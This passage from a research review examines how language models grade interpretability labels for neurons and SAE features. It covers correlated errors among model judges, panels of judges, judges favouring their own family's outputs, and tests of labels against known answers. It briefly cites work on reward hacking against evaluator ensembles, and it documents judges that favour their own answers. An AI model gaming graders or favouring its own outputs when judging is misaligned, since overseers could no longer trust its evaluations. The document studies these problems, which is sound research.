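Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the total into a probability. When every item had the same difficulty, the correlation that this formula did not explain was strongly positive, as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary, most of that correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

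The method behind that objection infers difficulty from the same models' answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. The objection would be serious if we had an independent measure of difficulty. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, which presumably share much of their training, the models' excess correlation vanished. It returned as models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough formula can explain away any correlation. On HuggingFace, where the models are more varied, they still found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects, and they conclude that some of the similarity there is real.

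A wrong label that two graders accept does the same damage whether the label was hard to judge or the graders share a bias, but the remedy depends on the cause. If difficulty explains most of the shared errors, switching to another company's model will do little, and a more accurate grader or an easier test would help more.

### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues, whose false-agreement formula the previous section used, come closest to asking how much a second overseer helps. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. The datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive.

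Each model's verdict was measured in two ways. The first was the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for claims with known answers. Two types of probe were used. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe directly fits a boundary between the two sets of activations.

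| Pairs of probes | Error correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic, different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both types of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. False agreement differed little, and with logistic probes it was slightly higher for cross-family pairs. Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families. False agreement was then 8.4% for both kinds of pair with logistic probes, and with mass-mean probes it was still lower for cross-family pairs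 (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%).

The formula shows why that gain is small. In the three-family comparison with mass-mean probes, the overlap due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the overlap expected by chance rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. Removing the correlation completely would still leave about half of the false agreement. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a researcher learns far more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

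Probes on activations reduced false agreement. The models' own answers led to more of it partly because the models say "Yes" too readily, so Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the threshold for the answers until they accepted as many claims as the probes did. Pairs of models then both accepted 13.3% of false claims through their answers and 9.1% through mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater accuracy. The errors did not become more independent, with a correlation of 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because only the probes were trained on labelled claims.

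### Contradictions as a check without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also measured how much shared error they could detect using the pairs of opposite claims described in the previous section. They calculated the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims, and call it the consistency floor because the true rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

With the models' ordinary answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. These errors were easy to catch because a model that says "Yes" to almost everything constantly contradicts itself. After the threshold adjustment, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%, and for probes it accounted for 5% to 77%. Much of the rest consisted of mistakes that both models made consistently, which produce no contradictions.

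The floor works worst on the models people would most want as graders, because a model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero however many mistakes it shares with another model. A researcher could apply the same idea to labels by asking two graders whether a text fits a label and, separately, whether it fails to fit. This would expose graders that contradict themselves, but not two graders that both apply the label "gerunds" to every word ending in "-ing", because their answers would be consistent.

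### Panels of judges

Adding more models to a panel may not make up for the errors they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Guneet Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the previous section's formula for panels, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

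The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. On two further datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated weighting of the judges recovered at most 11% of the shortfall relative to independent judges, and having them reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

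Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible readings. These pairs don't account for most of the result, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Using models from different vendors reduced the correlation between their errors about as little here as in Gorbett and colleagues' data. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found similarly small gaps among 15 newer models. Correlations were 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38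 on a harder one.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model in a panel is wrong at once. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on about 2.1% of problems. The count is small, and a few faulty answer keys could account for part of it. But when every model is wrong, voting or choosing among their answers can't produce a correct one. The same is true of a panel of graders if they all accept some of the same wrong labels.

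Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging case from Amazon in *SynthAVE*. They ran seven models with three prompts each, 21 judges in all, to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, hardly more than for Kohli's nine. Yet the majority vote beat every single judge, and when an expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts, none was wrong. With 100 checks the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, well below Kohli's 9.1%. Unanimity can apparently still be informative with few effective votes when the question is clear and the answer is in the text. Varying the model also helped more than varying the prompt, as three judges from three families were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three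 prompts.

### Errors that every judge shares

A panel's scores cannot reveal how much error all its members have in common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in a few lines. Write judge j's score for an item as

rⱼ = q + eⱼ

where q is the item's true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Add any amount h to q and subtract it from every judge's error, and all the scores stay the same. If five judges each give a label 0.8, the label may deserve 0.8, or it may deserve 0.5 and all five may be 0.3 too generous.

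Averaging over more judges does not remove the error they share. Disagreement among the judges depends only on the errors they don't share, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab conclude that an outside measure of quality, or some further assumption, is necessary. Using another language model as that measure is risky, since two that they tried as references had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

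Shared error does more harm when someone uses the scores to choose among labels. If a pipeline generates K labels for a feature and keeps the one the panel scores highest, it will tend to pick a label whose faults the panel misses. For normally distributed errors, Afrin and Shihab bound the average overstatement of the chosen label's quality at √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the panel's error, plus any constant bias. With ten labels, the bound is about 2.1 standard deviations plus that bias.

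### From questions to features

There is good reason not to apply these correlations directly to feature labels. Two models may both give the wrong date for a treaty because they learned it from the same web pages, but a grader doesn't need the date to tell whether a text mentions a treaty. Detection and simulation give the grader both the label and the text, so a shared false belief about the world may never affect the grader's answers.

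The reply works less well against errors that come from shared habits of reading. Kohli's judges also had everything they needed in front of them, and their errors were as correlated as those on factual questions. On the items that all nine got wrong, about half of the confusions were answers of "contradiction" where the annotators had answered otherwise, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. A shared tendency to see contradictions where people don't is much like a shared tendency to read a label too broadly. Amazon's product checks suggest that such habits matter less when the question is clear, so the overlap in label graders' errors probably depends a good deal on how precise the labels are.

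The closest measurement on model internals comes from *From Input to Output* (2026), which describes an agent that interprets SAE features. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the agent's results on 250 features of Google's Gemma models, and GPT-5.6 Sol then judged them again without seeing the original scores. The two judges agreed on whether a result passed in 87.1% of cases for one score and 80.4% for the other, so one of them must have been wrong in the remaining 12.9% and 19.6%. The paper treats the agreement as evidence that its conclusions are reasonably stable across the two judges, which is fair, but the judges could have made any number of the same mistakes in the cases where they agreed.

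## Do graders favour labels written by their own kind?

A grader might score its own family's labels too high because it favours their writing style. Researchers have studied this self-preference mainly in judges that compare two answers to an ordinary prompt. In the best-known early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), language models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them over other summaries. Models that were better at recognising their own text tended to favour it more.

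Such results are hard to interpret because a good model's answers are often better than the alternatives. A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time is unbiased if they really are better 70% of the time. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to account for answer quality, and much of the apparent bias has disappeared.

### Separating bias from quality

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the judge's average probability of voting for its own answer minus that answer's true win rate. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, u its average probability of voting for itself in those cases, and v the same probability when its answer is worse. Then

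bias = au + (1 − a)v − a = (1 − a)v − a(1 − u)

The first term on the right is undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and the second is deserved credit it fails to give. With a = 0.6, u = 0.85 and v = 0.40, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09, so the bias is 0.07. Because the two terms can cancel, Roytburg and colleagues focus on v.

Even v can be misleading, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to spot a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote that answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured the vote again. If the judge in the example gave those replacement answers a probability of 0.36, only 0.04 of the original 0.40 would be due to who wrote the answers.

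They applied this check to the designs of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On the kind of news summaries used in the 2024 study, the effect even changed direction. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 47% to 49%, but it gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so these figures depend on its judgment.)

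On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, seven of 11 judges still favoured their own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin. The margin was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates answer quality with "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of three models from other families. It measures a judge's favouritism as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus their win rate in the gold judgments. In one comparison between answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The gold win rate was 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although the two models' verdicts alone would suggest that each slightly favoured itself. The gold judgments are imperfect and matched human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled comparisons.

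The two studies seem to disagree about how self-preference changes with model size. Chen and colleagues found much less of it in larger models, with a score of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Roytburg and colleagues, using answers from the same AlpacaEval prompts, found after their correction that it rose with size, from no excess for the 0.5B model to 4.9 points for the 7B, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. The likely explanation is that the smallest model can hardly judge at all. It gave its own inferior answers a probability of 49.8%, about what random guessing would give. A judge that guesses at random overrates its own answers by 42 points if they deserve to win 8% of the time, even if it has no preference for them. Using a larger grader probably does make scores more accurate, but it doesn't protect against self-preference.

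### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Another way to control for answer quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against the other models' equally good ones. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times.

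Yang and colleagues subtracted a baseline from this rate: how often the same judge chose a given answer twice when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answers 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

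| Result | Number of judges | Range of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured their own answers | 8 | +0.090 to +0.307 |
| Near zero | 3 | −0.001 to +0.035 |
| Favoured other models' answers | 9 | −0.229 to −0.043 |

A grader from the explainer's family could as easily be too harsh as too generous. Because these biases can cancel out, the average bias across many graders can be close to zero even when most of them are biased.

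The equal-quality pairs are only roughly equal. Three human experts sorted answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen close cases. The baseline also removes less than they claim. It counts each outside pair from both sides, so a judge's preference for bulleted lists, for example, cancels out of the baseline. But if the judge also writes bulleted lists, that preference will still raise the votes for its own answers.

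Style seems to account for a good part of self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A label is usually only a phrase or a sentence, which leaves far less room for stylistic differences that a grader could favour.

### Whether prediction leaves room for taste

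Kim and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, expect self-preference to be milder in DECODE because the grader classifies texts and doesn't rate quality.

Other systems do ask for a rating. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature, then returns a description and a rubric score in the same reply. The paper validates GPT-4o's annotations against those of human annotators, but the score doesn't include any test of predictions about new text. Nothing in the calculation prevents a bias towards GPT-4o's own descriptions from raising the score.

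The arithmetic of a detection test supports Kim and colleagues. Suppose a grader favours a label and so accepts five more of the 50 active texts and five more of the 50 inactive ones as matching it. The first change raises balanced accuracy by five points and the second lowers it by five, so the score stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench uses ten random texts and four chosen for their activity, so this generosity would usually lower a label's score. A grader can only raise the score by telling active texts from inactive ones more accurately, which liking the label doesn't help it do.

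However, a grader does benefit from understanding a label the same way its writer does, as with the label "gerunds" in the earlier example. It could therefore give its own family's labels higher scores without any favouritism. The classification argument rules out a bonus from taste, but not one from shared understanding.

Most judges favoured their own wrong answers on MMLU questions, even though these questions have definite correct answers. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the judges may have found the style of argument persuasive. That test measured the judge's vote, whereas detection checks each of the grader's answers against the target's activations. This check protects the score, and a test on factual material without it would be open to the same bias.

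Narrower questions seem to reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had the more biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most criteria won overall. Bias fell by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained. Sorting texts by a label is an even narrower task, but nobody has measured how much further the bias falls.

If graders responded only to a label's meaning, rewording it would not change its score. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing labels and measuring what share of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between features. A share of 1 would mean that wording had no effect.

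| Test | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Simulation and detection did well, which supports Kim and colleagues on those two tests. Fuzzing did badly, although it is a classification task like detection. Its scores were unstable under every change van der Ben and colleagues made, so the low values may be mostly noise. They neither show nor rule out that a grader does better with its own family's phrasing. DECODE uses fuzzing as one of its three scores.

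### What happened when researchers swapped the models

Paulo and colleagues come closest to testing this directly on features. They compared labels from different explainers and, separately, scores from different graders. When Llama 3.1 70B is both explainer and grader, the scores are the same in both comparisons, so the first presumably used Llama as the grader throughout and the second used Llama's labels throughout. The figures are medians, and "Claude" is Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

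| Explainer | Grader | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | Llama 70B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | Claude | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Llama 70B gave Claude's labels scores within 0.01 of its own, some higher and some lower. It simulated features best from labels written by people, though the human labels and all the simulation scores cover only 100 features. Labels from Llama 8B, a smaller model from the same family, scored worst. If Llama 70B favours labels from its own family, the effect is too small to make up for weaker labels.

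This result doesn't rule out a bonus. Paulo and colleagues note that they hadn't tuned their prompts for Claude and that its labels might have been better if they had. Even without tuning, Claude's labels may have been better than Llama's. If they should have scored 0.03 higher, and Llama gave its own labels a bonus of 0.03, the scores would be level. The tests may also be poor at telling labels apart. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that in fuzzing, a rule can often pick the right answer without the label.

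The missing combination is Claude grading its own labels. On detection, Llama gave its own labels 0.74 and Claude's labels 0.01 more, while Claude scored Llama's labels 0.02 lower than Llama did. If we treat these medians as averages, Claude should give its own labels 0.74 − 0.02 + 0.01, or 0.73, if neither model favours its own family. A score of 0.83 would mean an average bonus of 0.05 for the two families.

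No published study appears to have had graders from several model families each score neuron or feature labels written by several families. Two studies, one by Kim and colleagues and one by van der Ben and colleagues, used labels from more than one family but only one grader. The explainers in Kim and colleagues' study also worked from different inputs. In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini grades its own labels.

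### The crossed design

In a crossed design, two families, A and B, each write labels for the same features and grade both sets. Here is an invented result.

| | A grades | B grades |
|---|---|---|
| A explains | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B explains | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Grader A scores its own labels 0.08 higher (0.80 against 0.72), which may be because it favours them or because it writes better labels. Grader B's scores alone would suggest a bias of only 0.02 (0.76 minus 0.74).

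Using all four numbers removes the difference in quality. A's labels score 0.06 higher with grader A than with grader B, while B's labels score 0.04 lower with grader A. The gap between these two differences is the interaction:

(0.80 − 0.74) − (0.72 − 0.76) = 0.10

Suppose each score is the sum of the explainer's quality, the grader's general leniency, and a bonus s if the two belong to the same family. In the interaction, each explainer and each grader appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their terms cancel. This leaves one bonus for each family, so the interaction equals 2s. Since it is 0.10, s = 0.05.

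The row averages are 0.77 and 0.74, so A's labels are better by 0.03. The original gap of 0.08 was therefore 0.03 from quality and 0.05 from the bonus. Grader B's gap was only 0.02 because the 0.03 quality difference is subtracted from its 0.05 bonus.

The design gives only the average of the two bonuses. The same four scores would appear if A had a bonus of 0.10, B had none, and A's labels were actually 0.02 worse than B's. Unequal bonuses are quite likely, given that Yang and colleagues found judges biased in both directions. Scores from a third family, C, could separate the two bonuses. If C scored A's labels 0.03 higher than B's, both bonuses would be 0.05. If C scored them 0.02 lower, A's bonus would be 0.10 and B would have none. This assumes that C is no more similar to one family than to the other, which its maker's name can't guarantee.

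Both explainers would need the same example texts and both graders the same test texts, since different random draws can change scores by more than the bonus. The target should at first come from neither family, because a grader related to the target might predict its activations better for reasons unrelated to the label. Repeating the experiment with a target from family A would then show whether the relationship between grader and target also matters.

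A positive interaction on detection would most likely come from shared reading, since liking a label doesn't improve predictions. Researchers could check this by having a third model paraphrase every label, much as Chen and colleagues rewrote answers. If the interaction disappeared, it would have come from the wording. They could also have the same graders rate the labels for quality. Kim and colleagues' argument implies the interaction should be clearly smaller on detection than on these ratings.

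The experiment would not need many features. Each feature gives an estimate of the bonus, and if those estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10, 400 features would give the average bonus to within about 0.01. Running detection on both sets of labels would cost about $5 with Llama 70B and $44 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on Paulo and colleagues' price estimates.

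## Labels tested against new inputs and known answers

A crossed design could show that related models score each other's labels too generously, but not which labels are wrong. To identify those, researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the explainer. Some have taken new sentences that fit a label and checked whether the neuron responded to them. A few have built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew in advance.

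### Sentences that should activate the neuron

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. They picked the 300 at random from the about 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of OpenAI's results. They treated each label as a prediction that the neuron is active on every phrase that fits the label and on no other phrase.

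GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and wrote a sentence around each one. Huang and colleagues also searched a large corpus for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those phrases fit the label. Precision is the share of fitting phrases that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating phrases that fit the label.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons. Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a label that scored 0.95 in simulation was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8.

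A neuron labeled "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron, labeled as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "major" and "enormous" as on "minor" and "tiny". In most cases, though, the unexpected phrases had no clear connection to the label.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company and may well interpret labels similarly. But Huang and colleagues checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest along with any ambiguous ones, so a person had approved the interpretation behind each result. A stronger objection is that they counted any activation above zero as active. The simulation score gives weak activations little weight, and some of the missing recall may be weak responses that the labels were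 never meant to cover. The zero threshold doesn't explain the precision figure, though, because the neurons didn't respond at all to 36% of the phrases that should have activated them.

### Swapping activations between sentences

The second test checked whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". Huang and colleagues ran sentences like this while replacing the activations of selected neurons with their values from a matching sentence, such as one about Japan. If those neurons carry the location, the model should now answer "Tokyo".

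They did this for a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of the GPT-4 labels. For each concept, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well GPT-4's explanation scored. They then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer, and counted how often the output changed as expected.

Neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as the same number of random neurons, except that those with labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept did far better than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked it best accounted for 80% of the effect. This third method had the advantage of using activations on the test inputs themselves, but it shows that useful neurons existed and that choosing by label mostly missed them.

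Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Even a perfect label for one neuron would therefore have failed this test, so the failures are partly due to using neurons as the unit of analysis. The results also cover only 2023 labels for an old, small model, and don't carry over directly to SAE features or newer explainers.

### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random excerpts would overrate mistaken labels regardless of the grader. This could explain why GPT-4 gave high scores to its own mistaken labels, without assuming that it repeated the mistakes when grading.

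They illustrate the general problem with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary "pets" neuron is active on the first three. The last column gives intersection over union (IoU), the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
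| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", "animal" ties with it on recall, and "dog" and "cat" tie with it on precision. Only intersection over union (IoU) ranks "pet" above all three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with a correct concept and removes a random half of its items, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds random items until the concept covers twice as many. A sound measure should give the altered concept a lower score, and the table shows how often some of the measures did.

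| Measure | Score fell after deleting items | Score fell after adding items |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, top-activating and random items | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all items | 99.4% | 99.9% |

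A measure passed only if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons on both tests, and also on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Five of the 18 measures passed: F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Two were borderline and the other 11 failed, usually because they handle rare concepts badly.

The same paper includes a test with known answers. For some units, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, the correct concept is the class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how reliably the correct pairings ranked highest, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary correlation reached 0.88, and correlation on top-activating and random items reached 0.66. This comparison used a mix of true annotations and labels from models.

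F1 can still mislead if the test items are unrepresentative. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) computes F1 for its feature descriptions from held-out active samples and random negatives. In the earlier "negation" example, F1 would be 0.98 on 50 active texts and 50 random ones, but 0.34 on the whole corpus. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking test phrases from the label itself, so the test of an overly broad label included cases where the label was wrong.

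### Labels based on what a feature does

Methods for writing labels have improved since 2023. Explainers now often receive examples from several activation levels, and Transluce, a research organisation, generates several candidate labels for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. The larger change is to describe a feature's effect on the model's output, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues do in two ways in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

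The cheaper way needs one matrix multiplication. If v is the feature's direction and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, they compute

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The other way is to run the model on 32 random prompts, hold the feature at a high value, and record which tokens' scores change most. In both cases GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a label.

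One feature is active on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither fact is much use alone, but together they describe a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

One study tested labels against both the inputs that activate a feature and the outputs the feature affects. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, the target model generated three sets of text, one with the labeled feature turned up and two with a random feature turned up. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

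On SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, ordinary labels passed the output test 49% of the time, and output-based labels, which come from the matrix multiplication, passed 57%. Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and labels that combined both sources of evidence did best overall. Some of the output-based labels' advantage on the output test was to be expected, because they were written from tokens that a steered model tends to produce.

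GPT-4o mini both wrote the labels and judged the output test. A bias towards its own labels is unlikely to matter much, because it wrote all the competing labels and still had to identify the right text. However, it could have been helped by interpreting a label in a way that other readers would not. The input test is more independent, because Gemini had to interpret GPT-4o mini's labels and the result depended on the feature's real activations.

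Choosing labels by simulation score apparently improved their results on that test, which uses new sentences written by an outside model. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ordinary labels passed 85.6% of the time, and Transluce's labels, chosen by simulation score, passed 89.8% of the time, though Transluce's process was also more complex in other ways. The test is lenient because it depends on a difference in average activation, as does the measure that failed the missing labels test. The label "dogs" would easily pass even if the neuron responds to all pets.

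Testing on new text can also show that a feature was wrongly considered inactive. No text in Neuronpedia's data activated certain Gemma features, which researchers call "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based labels and token lists to find text that activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the main stream, and 9% of those from another part of the layers. An explainer and a grader that both relied on Neuronpedia's data would have treated these features as dead.

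### Functions with a known description

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of small functions whose behaviour they chose themselves. It has 1,000 functions that work on numbers, 1,000 that work on strings of letters, and 275 that imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to words about road transport. A language model picks inputs for a function, receives the outputs, and writes a description of the function. For the number and string functions, it also writes code meant to behave the same way.

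A program can grade GPT-4's code by running it, without a language model. For string functions, the code must give exactly the right output on ten test inputs, and GPT-4's code did so for 23% of the functions. A language model graded GPT-4's English descriptions of the same functions and judged 82% of them successful.

Much of that gap exists because the second test is easier. The grader receives the description and three examples, one from the real function and two from other functions, and picks the example that matches the description. A vague description is often enough to pick correctly. Still, a reader who saw only the second figure would think GPT-4 understood most of these functions.

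The grader was a fine-tuned version of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. The original Vicuna-13B produced the outputs of the 275 imitation modules. The road transport "neuron", for instance, outputs the probability Vicuna assigns to a word being related to road transport, which was 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle" and 0.13 for "train". Part of the answer key therefore consists of Vicuna's associations, which the grader may share.

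A human check suggests that this did little harm. Three people repeated the grader's task on a sample of 25 modules that respond to a concept and 25 that map one thing to another. The rank correlation between their scores and the grader's was 0.90 for the first type and 0.89 for the second. On the first type, people gave GPT-4's descriptions an average score of 0.71, and the grader gave them 0.66.

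Known answers can also be used to test the grader. Given the correct description of a string function, GPT-4 picked the right example 90% of the time, and the fine-tuned Vicuna did so 96% of the time. These figures show how often a grader fails a correct label, but not how often it passes a wrong one, which matters more for false agreement.

*FIND* contains some evidence on wrong labels. Some of its modules have a built-in exception. One, for example, returns the capital of any country, but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. GPT-4 almost always missed the exception and described the simpler rule. The grader still scored these descriptions slightly higher than descriptions of modules without an exception. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest that the test was too forgiving, since only two of its ten items involved the exception. A description that omits the exception can still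 lead to correct answers on the other eight and, with guesses on those two, an average score of 87%.

In another test, GPT-4 compared a description directly with the true one. It judged that "related to road transportation" and "related to transportation" described the same function, accepting the kind of overly broad label that explainers tend to write even though it had been given the correct answer. GPT-4 also wrote the best descriptions in the benchmark, so the explainer and grader may share a blind spot, but nobody tested whether a grader from another company would have been stricter.

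### Artificial vision neurons

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, from the same research group, built 85 artificial neurons for images and used them to test MAIA, a system in which GPT-4V runs experiments on a neuron before labelling it. MAIA can look up the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, and edit an image to test, for example, whether removing a bowtie lowers the activation.

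Each artificial neuron is an image detector that responds to what a phrase describes. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes; some to either of two, such as trains or instruments; and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

Human judges recruited online did the main grading. They saw the true label and two competing descriptions, and chose the description that better matched the label. They preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, an older system that labels a fixed set of images, in 73% of trials. MAIA won 53% of trials against human experts who had used the same tools. Because people compared the descriptions with a known answer, an interpretation shared only by language models couldn't have produced these results.

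A description can win this comparison and still be wrong. In the paper's example, the true label is "tail" and the choices are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first would win easily, even though it leaves out every tail that isn't fluffy.

In a second test, GPT-4 read each description and wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't. Another copy of GPT-4 then matched the descriptions to the prompts, and the researchers measured the neuron's activation on the resulting images. MAIA's labels again did about as well as the experts'. But GPT-4 was interpreting labels written by GPT-4V, a closely related model, and Oikarinen and colleagues class this kind of score among those that favour overly narrow labels.

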